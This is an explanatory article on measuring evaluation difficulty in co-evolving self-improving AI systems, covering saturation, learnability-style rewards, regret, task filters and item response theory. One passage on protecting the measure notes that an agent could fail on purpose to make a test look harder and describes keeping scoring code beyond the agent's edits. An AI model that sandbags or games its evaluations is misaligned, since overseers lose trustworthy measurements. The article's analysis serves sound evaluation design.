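# What makes an evaluation harder as a self-improving AI system gets better, and how to measure it

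## Why the test has to change, and what "harder" could mean

A self-improving AI system is a program that changes parts of itself, measures whether each change helped, and builds its next version on the changes that did. The system is usually an *agent*, which is a language model together with the tools, prompts and code that let it carry out tasks. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement as a process in which such a system obtains and commits updates to its own model or to the components around it.

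The measuring step is an *evaluation*, or test, which consists of a set of tasks, a rule for grading each attempt, and the conditions under which the agent works. Most self-improving systems so far have used the same evaluation in every round. Agents now outgrow fixed tests quickly, so newer systems let the test change as the agent improves. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, who built one such system at the University of Cambridge in 2026, write that "the evaluation also gets harder, and the bar keeps rising" in step with the agent's progress. Nobody has settled what "harder" means there or how to measure it, even though scores on the changing test are often the main evidence that the system is improving.

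Judging changes was already the weak point of much older programs. EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat built in the early 1980s, could rewrite its own problem-solving rules, but Ren and colleagues recount that its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the output and pruned bad rules by hand. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, needs no such user because it rewrites its code only when it can prove that the rewrite is beneficial. Nobody can supply such a proof for a realistic agent, so current systems run a test instead.

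### The loop, and why it stalls

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop that several later systems have built on. It starts with a single coding agent and keeps every working version in an archive. Each round selects a parent from the archive, and agents with higher test scores and fewer offspring are more likely to be chosen. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at the test, proposes one new feature, and adds it to its own code, while the underlying language model stays frozen. The new version then takes the test. On SWE-bench, a collection of repairs to real Python projects, it first gets ten tasks to check that it works at all, then fifty more if it does. If it solves over 40% of those sixty and ranks among the two best so far, it is tested on a total of 200.

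The last step is to keep the child or discard it. Zhang and colleagues keep any child that compiles and can still edit code, so a low score only makes it less likely to be chosen as a parent. Simpler loops keep a child only when it beats its predecessor. In both designs, the score guides the search. Over 80 rounds of Zhang and colleagues' search, the best agent's *pass rate*, the share of tasks it gets right, rose from 20% to 50%.

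Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, call the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes the "improver". They point out that recursive self-improvement requires the improver itself to get better, and that better agents do not show that it has.

This procedure never changes the test. The system in *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) works the same way. It receives a benchmark suite at the start, and each later step either tests an existing agent or adds a new one to the archive. If an agent passes 58 of 60 tasks, its best possible child can pass only two more. But language models vary from run to run, so an unchanged copy of the parent might also gain or lose a task or two by luck. From then on, the system chooses parents largely on random differences in score.

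The name for this state is *saturation*. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, define it by two conditions: the top models are statistically indistinguishable, and their scores are close to the highest that anyone observes on the test. Human performance plays no part in the definition, since models can pass the human level and still differ measurably from one another. To grade saturation they take the gap between the best score s₁ and the fifth-best s₅, and divide it by the standard error of that gap:

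The saturation index is S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE and SE = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n ).

Here n is the number of test items. The index runs from 0 to 1 and approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to the standard error. For a test of 1,000 items on which the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 93%, the standard error is about 0.06, R is about 0.34 and S is 0.89, which counts as high saturation.

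Akhtar and colleagues found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used language benchmarks. That count depends heavily on their choice to divide by √n instead of n, which keeps very large benchmarks from dominating. Dividing by n would lower the score in the example above from 0.89 to about 0.03. In their own check, switching to n left only 18.3% of the benchmarks in the same one of five saturation bands but barely changed their ranking (a correlation of 0.92). The ranking is therefore more reliable than the count. Developers' choice of tests also suggests saturation. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), several frontier models have scored above 90 on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and recent reports on models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 omit it in favour of harder tests. Cost or marketing could also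 explain some of those omissions.

Saturation need not be a failure. If the test was sound and covered the ability in question, scores clustered near the top mean that agents have mastered the task. Even so, the self-improvement loop can no longer use those scores to find further improvements.

A search can also stall well below the maximum score. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) ran a search with a fixed evaluation on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software-engineering tasks. Its best agent passed 75.0% of a *held-out test*, made up of tasks not used to train the agent or choose between its versions, and the search found no better coder for the rest of its run. A second search, which added a code reviewer and replaced it with better ones as the search went on, reached 82.1% on the same tasks, so the first had stalled below the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues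 would call this *stagnation*, where the leading candidates look alike even though they haven't reached the ceiling. Harder tasks fix saturation, but a stagnant search may need a finer or different signal.

### Four things a designer can change

Zhang and colleagues suggested letting the tasks evolve with the agent. In a *co-evolving system*, the agent and its evaluation each change in response to the other. The designer can change the tasks, the opponents, the grader's standard or the conditions.

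The obvious way to change the test is to use new tasks. Iacob and colleagues had agents write reward functions, the scoring rules from which a simulated four-legged robot learns to move. The robot first had to walk forward, and then to walk past an obstacle that grew at each stage. They tested the results on jumping, which the search had never scored. All five searches with the growing obstacle produced a robot that jumped, compared with three of the five searches with the plain walking task.

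When an agent competes against an opponent, nobody has to write tasks. In *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, Simione and Nolfi (2019) evolved simulated predator robots against simulated prey. A predator scores by catching prey quickly, so its test gets harder whenever the prey get better at escaping and easier whenever they get worse.

The *grader* is the program, proof checker, person or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded. Its standard can rise while the tasks stay the same. Iacob and colleagues had three graders mark answers to Olympiad mathematics problems from 0 to 7. Their best proof-writing agent received 6 or more in 61.7% of the gradings and a full 7 in 48.3%. An older hand-built system got 55.0% by either standard. Moving the pass mark from 6 to 7 lowered the agent's pass rate by thirteen points, left the older system's unchanged,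 and reversed their order. Each figure has a standard error of about 6.5 points, so the reversal may be chance, but it is a warning that a stricter standard can lower some systems' scores more than others'.

Conditions are the easiest of the four to overlook, because they can change while the test's name and tasks stay the same. They include time, tools, and any help the agent receives. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passes 68.8% of DeepSWE tasks at low reasoning effort, 76.8% at medium and 83.0% at high. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, agents on the public leaderboard can see feedback from the real tests once and try again, but Zhang and colleagues did not show their agents this feedback. Their scores and the leaderboard's therefore come from different evaluations, even if the tasks are identical.

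### What a flat score can hide

The "Red Queen" in the Cambridge system's name comes from the biologist Leigh Van Valen, who proposed in 1973 that a species must keep adapting just to hold its place, because the species around it are adapting too. Solé (2022) recounts in *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen's "A New Evolutionary Law" (1973)* that the name refers to the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who says it takes "all the running you can do" to stay put.

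When the test changes between rounds, scores alone don't show whether the agent has improved. Suppose an agent passes 50% of its test in round 1 and 50% of a changed test in round 10. The agent may have improved while the test became correspondingly harder, neither may have changed in any way that matters, or the agent may have got worse while the test got easier. Simione and Nolfi make the same point about their robots. A period of level scores can mean that both populations have stagnated, or that each is improving fast enough to cancel the other's gains. A rising score is also ambiguous, because the opponents may have declined.

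Only contests that the loop never ran can distinguish the three histories. The figures below are invented to show the pattern.

| Between rounds 1 and 10 | Round-10 agent, round-10 test | Round-10 agent, round-1 test | Round-1 agent, round-10 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both advanced | 50% | 90% | 10% |
| Both stood still | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Both declined | 50% | 10% | 90% |

An ordinary progress chart contains only the first column of scores. *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots* (Cartlidge and Bullock, 2004) calls plots of such relative scores "effectively meaningless", because an observer cannot tell from them whether a system is progressing, drifting at random, or cycling through strategies it has already used. That is fair for the scores taken alone, but the system may still be progressing, and showing that it is requires other evidence.

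### Harder for whom?

The assumption behind the table above, that agents and tests all fall on a single scale from weak to strong, can fail with just two agents and two tasks.

| | Task X | Task Y |
|---|---|---|
| Agent P | 80% | 40% |
| Agent Q | 30% | 60% |

Task Y is harder than task X for agent P but easier for agent Q. More attempts would not change this, because these are the agents' true pass rates. Pass rates therefore can't depend only on how far an agent's ability exceeds a task's difficulty. If they did, the same task would be harder for every agent.

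The same pair could occur in a self-improvement loop. The system starts with P, which passes X 80% of the time, and the designer replaces X with Y to make the test harder. P's score falls to 40%, as expected from a harder test. The search then finds Q, which scores 60%, as expected from a better agent. Both interpretations are correct for Y, but Q passes X only 30% of the time. The system has become 50 percentage points worse at its original task, and the recorded scores of 80%, 40% and 60% don't show it.

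Real tests similarly differ in which model they favour. Iacob and colleagues describe two coding benchmarks from 2026, both built to separate models that older tests could not. DeepSWE, whose tasks were rewritten to prevent memorisation, favoured OpenAI's GPT-5.5. FrontierCode, which requires code to be fit to merge into a project as well as correct, favoured Anthropic's Claude. A designer who switched from one to the other would have changed which model a loop ranked higher, whether or not the second test was harder in general.

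"Harder" therefore needs a more specific definition, and there are three ways to give it one. The first is to name a reference agent, so that Y is harder than X *for P*. The second is to average over a reference group, though the answer then depends on who is in the group. With equal numbers of P and Q, the averages are 55% on X and 50% on Y, so Y is harder. With one P for every three Qs, they are 42.5% and 55%, so X is harder. The order flips where P makes up three-sevenths of the group. The third is to define difficulty from the task itself, for instance by the number of steps a solution requires. This avoids the disagreement between P and Q, but the resulting number may not predict either one's results.

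### What a good measure has to do

A measure of hardness has to establish which of two tests is harder, and under what reference. Knowing only that agents score differently on them doesn't settle this. Sometimes neither test is harder, as with X and Y when P and Q both count, and a measure that always ranks one test above the other hides this.

Scores also have to be comparable across rounds, so that 60% in round 3 and 60% in round 9 can go on one chart. That takes an *anchor*, something that stays fixed while the rest changes. This can be a set of tasks, a set of labelled examples, or an old agent. Iacob and colleagues check their coders and graders against fixed answers throughout, so they can name the best one of a whole run. For their paper-writing agents, which face only a changing grader, they name a best agent for each stage and bring in outside judges afterwards. The drawback of using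 a fixed set of tasks as an anchor is that agents outgrow it.

The measure must reflect the ability that the designer cares about. Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that a higher score on coding tests indicates a better coder, and hence an agent better at rewriting its own code. They tested part of this assumption by moving agents between benchmarks. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench passed 28.9% of Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent. The agent that evolved on Polyglot showed a much smaller gain on SWE-bench, passing 24.5% compared with 20.0%. This is decent evidence that the agents had learned more than the quirks of one test, but weaker evidence that they had become better at modifying themselves. A test can also become harder for reasons unrelated to the ability it is meant to measure. Zhang and colleagues chose a version of SWE-bench that people had screened so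 that every task was solvable, yet Akhtar and colleagues cite a later finding by OpenAI that correct solutions are rejected on many of its frequently failed tasks.

Finally, the agent must not be able to inflate the measure. Designers already take steps to protect the score. Zhang and colleagues keep the archive and the selection of parents outside the code that an agent may edit. Iacob and colleagues fix the scoring code, let the agent that makes the edits see results only on training tasks, and use separate tasks to choose between versions. But if a test counts as hard because the current agent fails it, an agent that gets worse or fails on purpose makes the unchanged test look harder, and protecting the scoring code doesn't prevent this.

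## Measuring difficulty by how the current agent performs

Most designers of co-evolving systems measure a task's difficulty by how often the agent they are training fails it. This *agent-relative difficulty* changes whenever the agent does. Measuring it takes little extra work because the training loop already contains an agent and a grader. The designer runs the agent on a new task several times and counts the successes.

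If the agent succeeds in k of n attempts at a task, p̂ = k/n estimates its pass rate p, the probability that a single attempt succeeds. An agent that solves a task in six of eight attempts has an estimated pass rate of 0.75, and the task's difficulty for that agent is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25.

Designers want tasks that the agent can learn from, and they have found several ways to estimate this from counts of successes. Selecting only for the lowest pass rate would be a mistake, because a program that writes tasks could then do best by writing impossible ones.

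### Rewards for tasks of middling difficulty

*Learnability* is p(1 − p), the variance of a single pass-or-fail result when the agent passes with probability p. It peaks at 0.25, when p = 0.5. Variance matters because many reinforcement-learning methods compare several attempts at the same task and make the better ones more likely, and no attempt is better than the others if all succeed or all fail. Two attempts have different outcomes with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 50% when p = 0.5, 18% when p = 0.1, and zero when p is 0 or 1.

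A task that the agent passes 10% of the time has the same learnability, 0.09, as one it passes 90% of the time. Learnability estimates how useful a task is for training, but it doesn't show which of two tasks is harder.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used a reward that leans towards harder tasks. A single language model acts as both proposer and solver. As proposer it writes small Python tasks, such as a program and an input whose output the solver must predict. Running the program gives the correct answer. For each task, the proposer receives

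r = 1 − p̂ if 0 < p̂ < 1, and r = 0 if p̂ = 0 or p̂ = 1.

When the solver attempts a task eight times, the proposer receives a reward of 0.875 for one success, 0.5 for four, 0.125 for seven, and 0 for none. Zhao and colleagues say this favours tasks of "moderate difficulty", but the reward is highest when the solver succeeds exactly once.

The task difficulty that gives the proposer the highest average reward therefore depends on the number of attempts. With n attempts, a task with true pass rate p gives an average reward of (1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ, where the second term accounts for the cases where every attempt fails and the reward drops to zero. This average is highest at a pass rate of about 0.26 with 8 attempts, 0.17 with 16, and just under 0.05 with 100. Adding attempts to estimate the pass rate more precisely also pushes the proposer towards harder tasks.

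Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, worked without an answer key. They trained two copies of a language model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers each one ten times. The Solver's most common answer stands in for the correct one, and p̂ is the share of the ten answers that match it. The Challenger's reward is

r = 1 − 2|p̂ − ½|,

less a penalty for questions that closely resemble others in the same batch. The table compares the three measures for ten attempts, leaving out that penalty.

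| Successes out of ten (for R-Zero, matching answers) | Learnability | Absolute Zero reward | R-Zero reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | cannot occur |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.21 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 9 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Agreement among the Solver's answers is a risky substitute for correctness. If five of the ten answers are the same wrong number and the other five are wrong in different ways, the Challenger gets the full reward for a question the Solver never got right. If all ten answers share a mistake, the reward is zero, the same as for a question the Solver has mastered. According to VentureBeat's *Forget data labeling*, the Solver's majority answers were correct 79% of the time in the first iteration and less often later.

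Even an accurate measure of a model's uncertainty may not track the skill being trained. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) describes a system that builds on R-Zero and teaches a model to use tools on images, and calls uncertainty "an indirect and often unreliable proxy" for learning to use them. For example, a model's answers can be evenly split on a question that no tool would help with.

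The evidence that these rewards improve training is modest. When Zhao and colleagues prompted the proposer for tasks without training it, their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 45.4 on coding and mathematics benchmarks, compared with 46.8 under the full method and 39.8 before any training, so most of the gain did not need the proposer's reward. Huang and colleagues tested a related rule, which trains the Solver only on questions where three to seven of the ten answers agree. Removing the rule lowered the average mathematics score from 49.1 to 47.4 and the general-knowledge score from 31.2 to 26.7. But Huang and colleagues point out that the rule also removes ambiguous questions, so not all of that drop is due to difficulty.

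### Regret: comparing the learner with a stronger agent

Learnability and the Absolute Zero reward are both zero for a task that the agent never solves, even if a little more training would bring it within reach. *Regret* can separate such a task from an impossible one by using a second agent:

regret = the stronger agent's score − the learner's score.

Suppose the learner fails a maze every time. If a stronger agent solves it 80% of the time, the regret is 0.8. If both agents always fail or both always succeed, the regret is 0.

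The measure comes from *unsupervised environment design*, in which a program generates the environments that an agent trains in. Strictly, regret compares the learner with the best possible agent. That agent isn't available, so PAIRED, a method from 2020, trains a second agent alongside the learner to stand in for it. The generating program's reward is the difference between the two agents' scores, so it gets no reward for an impossible maze, because neither agent can solve it.

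The result depends on how capable the second agent is, because a solvable maze looks impossible if neither agent can solve it. *GASP* (Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by Alexander Rutherford and others that common approximations of regret can track the success rate more closely than they track true regret. Rutherford's group proposed learnability-based signals as an alternative.

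Regret still depends on the learner's performance. If the second agent passes a task 90% of the time and the learner's pass rate drops from 60% to 40%, regret rises from 0.3 to 0.5, although the task hasn't changed.

### Accepting or rejecting tasks

Some systems discard tasks that are too easy or too hard instead of scoring them. POET (2019) evolves obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers while it trains the walkers. It makes each new course by altering an old one, and keeps it only if an agent's score on it falls between a lower and an upper limit.

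XLand, a large family of simulated three-dimensional games from 2021, used a similar rule to build worlds in which an agent had to find an object. The process started from a single open room. It repeatedly altered an existing world and had the agent play 100 episodes in the new version without learning from them. The new world joined the training set if the agent succeeded in at least one episode but in fewer than half. The process also tracked the latest 100 episodes in each training world and removed any world that no longer met the rule.

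This rule admits much harder tasks than R-Zero's filter does, since one success in 100 is enough. Over time the worlds developed long routes, forks and narrow paths that the agent could fall off. The designers could see this by examining the worlds, but not from the agent's success rate, because the rule always kept that rate below one half.

XLand's main training process also compared the trained agent with one that acted at random, and accepted a task only if the trained agent did clearly better. This guards against misreading pass rates, since a 30% pass rate shows no skill if random actions also pass the task 30% of the time.

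A filter can also work without fixed limits. R-Few, the system in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), ranks each batch of questions by the solver's uncertainty and trains on the middle of the ranking. Every batch has a middle, so if all the questions became easier, R-Few would still train on the middle of the easier batch.

### Where to aim

Learnability peaks at a pass rate of 0.5, but training on tasks at that level does not necessarily produce the best agent. Jana and colleagues tested several target pass rates on programming problems. Their "goalposts" were 146 of 601 problems from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. Their model had failed each of these in all 100 attempts, both before training and at every checkpoint of several training runs.

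One model then plays both teacher and student. The teacher reads a goalpost and writes an easier version, the "lemma", which the system accepts if the student passes it in 30% to 70% of ten attempts. Working only from the lemma, the teacher next writes a harder version, the "lift", which the system accepts at a pass rate of 10% to 50%. The teacher's rewards for both come from one formula:

R(p; a, b) = [ (p/a) × ((1 − p)/(1 − a))^((1 − a)/a) ]^b

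The reward reaches its maximum of 1 when p equals the target a, and b sets how sharply it falls on either side. With a = 0.5 and b = 1, the formula becomes 4p(1 − p), which is four times learnability. For lemmas, Jana and colleagues keep the target of 0.5 and use a sharper peak (b = 5). For lifts, they set a = 0.1 and b = 1, so the reward is 1 for a lift that the student passes 10% of the time, about 0.31 at 30%, and about 0.03 at 50%.

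They compared this two-step method with versions in which the teacher writes only one problem per goalpost and aims for a single pass rate, either 0.3 or 0.1. The scores below are averages over three runs on 216 newer problems. Pass@1 is the percentage of problems the model solves in one attempt, and pass@20 is the percentage it solves at least once in 20 attempts.

| Target pass rate | Pass@1 | Pass@20 | Goalposts solved in any run |
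|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, then 0.1 | 18.3 | 33.7 | 11 |
| 0.3 only | 15.7 | 32.4 | 11 |
| 0.1 only | 17.1 | 33.4 | 2 |

On the newer problems, aiming for 0.1 did slightly better than aiming for 0.3. On the goalposts it did far worse, solving 0, 1 and 1 in the three runs, while aiming for 0.3 solved 6, 4 and 4. So the best target depends on what the designer wants from training. The benchmark differences are weak evidence, because one percentage point is about two problems and Jana and colleagues chose each run's best checkpoint using the same 216 problems. The goalpost difference is more convincing because it appeared in all three runs.

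What the training tasks are about also matters. All three versions beat the released Absolute Zero model's pass@20 score of 31.2. That model trained on tasks of suitable difficulty but had no goalposts to guide their subject matter.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, approach the choice mathematically. In their model of self-improvement, the agent answers n questions per round, keeps the answers that a verifier accepts, and trains on them. They derive a guaranteed minimum for the pass rate after a round, given the pass rate x before it. Leaving out some small correction terms, the minimum is

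F(x) = 1 − k/√x,

where k is proportional to 1/√n. A better agent produces more correct answers to train on, which raises the guarantee for the next round. Take k = 0.2 as an illustration. An agent that starts at 30% has a guarantee of 63% after one round and 75% after two, and the guarantee levels off near 77%. For an agent that starts at 3%, the formula gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing. The guarantee improves from round to round only if the starting pass rate is between about 4% and 77%. Four times as many questions would halve k and widen this range to roughly 1% to 89%. Agents outside the range may still improve, but the theory doesn't promise it.

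The theory also compares training on one difficulty level per round, from easiest to hardest, with training on an equal mixture of all levels in every round. The easy-to-hard order has the better guarantee when neighbouring levels differ moderately in difficulty, provided the agent starts out good enough and has enough questions per round. Intuitively, the order hardly matters if the levels are nearly alike, while too large a jump leaves the agent with few correct answers to learn from.

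The theory defines the levels by average pass rate and assumes that every model near the starting one ranks the levels in the same order. This rules out cases like the one in the previous section, where task X was harder for one of agents P and Q and task Y was harder for the other. The assumption is reasonable for one model after a little fine-tuning, but much less safe for a long search that rewrites the agent's tools and prompts or replaces its underlying model.

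### How much a few attempts can show

All these rules rely on estimated pass rates, usually from a small number of attempts. The standard error of an estimate is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n ).

With 8 attempts and a true pass rate of 0.5, the standard error is about 0.18, so estimates from 0.3 to 0.7 are common. With XLand's 100 episodes, the standard error falls to 0.05. Rare successes are a particular problem, because an agent that passes a task 10% of the time will fail all eight attempts with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%. Absolute Zero's formula would then give the proposer no reward for a task that the agent can sometimes solve.

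The same arithmetic applies to the lifts in GASP. Jana and colleagues use ten attempts and aim for a pass rate of 0.1. A task with a true pass rate of exactly 0.1 has no successes 35% of the time, and the system then rejects it. Another 7% of the time, it has at least three successes, enough to qualify as a lemma.

Choosing tasks by noisy estimates can also make an unchanged agent appear to improve. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of passing each task in a large set, and a designer runs it ten times on each task and labels the task "hard" if the agent passes three times or fewer. About 17% of the tasks will get that label by chance, with an average estimated pass rate of 26%. If the same agent attempts them again, it will pass about 50%, an apparent gain of 24 points. Designers can avoid this error by using one set of attempts to choose the tasks and a fresh set to measure the agent's starting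 pass rate.

More attempts reduce the noise, but some differences between tasks don't affect the pass rate at all. Once p reaches 0, a task just beyond the agent's ability has the same pass rate as one far beyond it, one that is impossible, or one whose grader rejects correct answers. In GASP, for example, the model failed all 146 goalposts in every attempt before training, so pass rate and learnability gave no way to choose among them. After training on lemmas and lifts, the model solved 11 of them at least once and never solved the other 135.

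A short run of failures doesn't establish that the pass rate p is 0. If an agent fails all eight attempts at a task, its true pass rate could still be as high as 31%, at the 95% confidence level. After 100 straight failures, the upper limit is still about 3%.

At the other end, a pass rate of 1 doesn't distinguish a task the agent has barely mastered from a trivial one. An agent may score 100% both on adding two single-digit numbers and on multiplying two four-digit numbers. Changing the conditions, for example allowing less time or fewer reasoning steps, might separate the two tasks, but the result would be a pass rate on a different evaluation.

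### A score that stays level by design

The main weakness of these measures is that, even with unlimited attempts, they can't show whether the problems themselves have become harder. Suppose a loop always chooses multiplication problems that its agent gets right half the time, and in round 1 these have five digits. By round 10 they might have seven digits if the agent has improved, or three if training has damaged it, but the recorded pass rate is 50% in every case.

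As the previous section described, a level score can hide progress, stagnation or decline. Here the selection rule itself keeps the score level. The rule may well choose the most useful problems for the agent at each stage, which is all it was built to do. But because it holds measured difficulty constant, that measurement can't show that the test became harder. If the agent declines, the loop will give it easier problems and the score will stay level.

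Huang and colleagues saw something close to this in R-Zero. Their 4-billion-parameter model's average score on mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6 to 49.1 over the first 45 training steps, then fell to 46.5 by step 60. Their 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked at 27.4 after 15 steps and fell to 25.2 by step 60. Both models were still better than before training. The target for the Challenger's reward stayed at 50% agreement throughout, both while the Solver was improving and while it was getting worse. Huang and colleagues found the decline because they also tested the models on fixed benchmarks.

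Pass rates become informative again when either the agent or the tasks stay fixed. In GASP, the lemmas and lifts change with the student, but the 146 original problems, called goalposts, stay the same. In systems like POET, every task may be new, so a later version of POET counts how many of the new environments agents go on to solve.

A designer can also record the features of the accepted tasks. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to turn written planning problems into mathematical ones. Their proposer is rewarded for features of the problem, including how many variables it really uses and how closely its constraints are linked. After each round, the solver attempts the new problems, and the features of those that are moderately difficult for it become the next target. Jiang and colleagues report that this trains a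 better model than a reward based on the solve rate. The features can also be measured without using the solver's score, so a designer can check whether the constraints are more closely linked in round 10 than in round 1. However, the target still depends on the solver, and if the solver gets worse, the target can move back towards simpler problems.

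## Putting changing tests on one scale

If a loop always picks tasks that its agent passes half the time, the pass rate can't show whether the tasks have become harder. Running old agents on new tasks and new agents on old ones could show this, but a long search produces too many agents and tasks to test every combination. Exam designers have a similar problem because they change the questions every year but still have to compare candidates from different years. They usually use *item response theory*, which estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty on a single scale.

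### From a table of results to a scale

The method starts from a table with a row for each agent and a column for each task. Some cells contain results, and the rest are empty because nobody ran that agent on that task. The simplest model, which Georg Rasch published in 1960, predicts every cell from two numbers:

probability of success = σ(θ − β), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here θ is the agent's ability and β is the task's difficulty. The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. It gives 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is 1 higher, 88% when it is 2 higher, and 12% when it is 2 lower.

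Fitting the model means working backwards from each pass rate p to θ − β, using the inverse of the sigmoid, the log-odds ln(p / (1 − p)). A pass rate of 50% gives a θ − β of 0, and a pass rate of 80% gives 1.39. In an invented example, a loop's test contains tasks 1 and 2 in round 1, and tasks 2 and 3 in round 10.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round-1 agent | 80% | 50% | not tried |
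| Round-10 agent | not tried | 80% | 50% |

Each agent averages 65% on its own test, so a progress chart would be flat. In the model, if we set the round-1 agent's ability to 0, its 50% on task 2 gives that task a difficulty of 0, and its 80% on task 1 gives that task a difficulty of −1.39. The round-10 agent has an 80% pass rate on task 2, so its ability is 1.39, and its 50% on task 3 gives that task a difficulty of 1.39 too. The agent's ability and the test's average difficulty both rose by 1.39.

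The fit also fills the empty cells, predicting that the round-1 agent would pass task 3 20% of the time and the round-10 agent would pass task 1 94% of the time. A designer can check both predictions with a few dozen attempts. If the round-10 agent passed task 1 only 60% of the time, the model would be wrong for these agents and tasks, and the estimate of 1.39 would be in doubt.

In this example, four results determine four unknowns exactly. Real tables have many more results than unknowns, and most results are single passes or failures, so software searches for the abilities and difficulties that make the whole table most probable. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) fits the model to 497 agents and 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, as a step towards predicting difficulty before any agent has tried a task. Given a random successful attempt and a random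 failed one, the fitted model assigns the successful one a higher probability of success 93.7% of the time. If every task is given the same difficulty, the figure is still 71.5%, because strong agents pass more often whatever the task. A good overall fit is therefore only weak evidence that the individual difficulties are right.

Unlike the measures in the previous section, a fitted difficulty need not change when the agent in training improves, because the improvement shows up as a higher ability. But the estimate depends on having suitable agents in the table. If every agent fails a task, the results give only a lower limit on its difficulty. The 135 programming problems that the GASP system's student never solved would each have only a lower limit until someone added a stronger agent. Krsteski and Meyer also warn that the fitted number reflects anything else that makes agents fail, such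 as a task being impossible to complete.

### Why two tests need something in common

Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change the differences between them, so the model's predictions stay the same. The scale therefore has no natural zero, and whoever fits the model has to choose one. Krsteski and Meyer set the average ability of their agents to zero, which works well for a single fit. Doing this separately for each round of a self-improving loop would be a mistake, because the average ability would be zero in every round and the agents' improvement would look like old tasks getting easier.

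The lack of a fixed zero also limits which tests can share a scale. Without task 2 in the example above, we know only that one agent passes task 1 80% of the time and another passes task 3 50% of the time. The second agent and its task could both be at 5 or both at −5, and the model would fit equally well. Thousands of extra attempts at the same two tasks would not help. Two tests can share a scale only if some task appears in both, some agent takes both, or a chain of such overlaps connects them. Exam designers call this *linking* and call the shared items *anchors*.

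A fitting program may return an answer even when nothing links the tests. Many programs, including Krsteski and Meyer's, assume that abilities and difficulties probably lie near zero. If two tests are unconnected, such a program will place both near zero, so they look similar only because of the assumption.

Either kind of anchor can fail. A shared task stops being a fair comparison if later agents have trained on it or seen its answer. A shared agent works only if it stays the same, which is hard to guarantee when it runs on a model that a company may update or withdraw.

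### Slopes and multiple abilities

The simple model assumes that one extra unit of ability raises the log-odds by the same amount on every task. A common extension gives each task or test its own slope α, also called its *discrimination*:

probability of success = σ(α(θ − β)).

A test with a steep slope separates agents sharply when their ability is near the test's difficulty, but poorly otherwise. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research institute uses to rank AI models. The index assigns the same difficulty, 145.4, to WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles.

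| Model's ability on the index | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Of the two tests, ARC-AGI is the harder one for a model at 140 but the easier one for a model at 150. So when two tests have different slopes, which one is harder can depend on the agent's ability, even if all agents lie on a single ability scale. A test's fitted difficulty gives only the ability at which the expected score crosses 50%.

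A more serious problem arises when tasks draw on different abilities. In the earlier example, agent P passed task X 80% of the time and task Y 40%, while agent Q passed X 30% of the time and Y 60%. In log-odds, Y is 1.79 harder than X for P and 1.25 easier for Q, but the one-ability model has to give each task a single difficulty for both agents. If both agents attempted both tasks the same number of times, the best fit predicts pass rates on X and Y of 62% and 58% for P, and 48% and 42% for Q. Every prediction is about 18 points off. The fitted difficulty of Y is 0.2 higher than that of X, and anyone who looked only at the fitted difficulties would not know that Y was easier for Q.

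One can instead give each agent two abilities and each task a slope for each of them:

probability of success = σ(α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ − β).

If X needs only the first ability and Y only the second, this model can reproduce all four pass rates. But it has four adjustable abilities to fit those four rates, so the fit is not evidence for the model unless it also holds across many more tasks. The model also cannot compare the difficulty of X with that of Y, because each ability's scale has its own arbitrary zero. If a designer replaces X with Y, the model can describe how the abilities that the test demands have changed, but it cannot give a single number for how much harder the test became.

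### Joining benchmarks built years apart

The largest attempts at linking use published benchmark scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, covering about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. It treats each benchmark as a single item with a difficulty and a slope, and a model's average score on the benchmark as its probability of success. It fixes the scale by giving WinoGrande, a common-sense reasoning test from 2019, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has an ability of 2.65.

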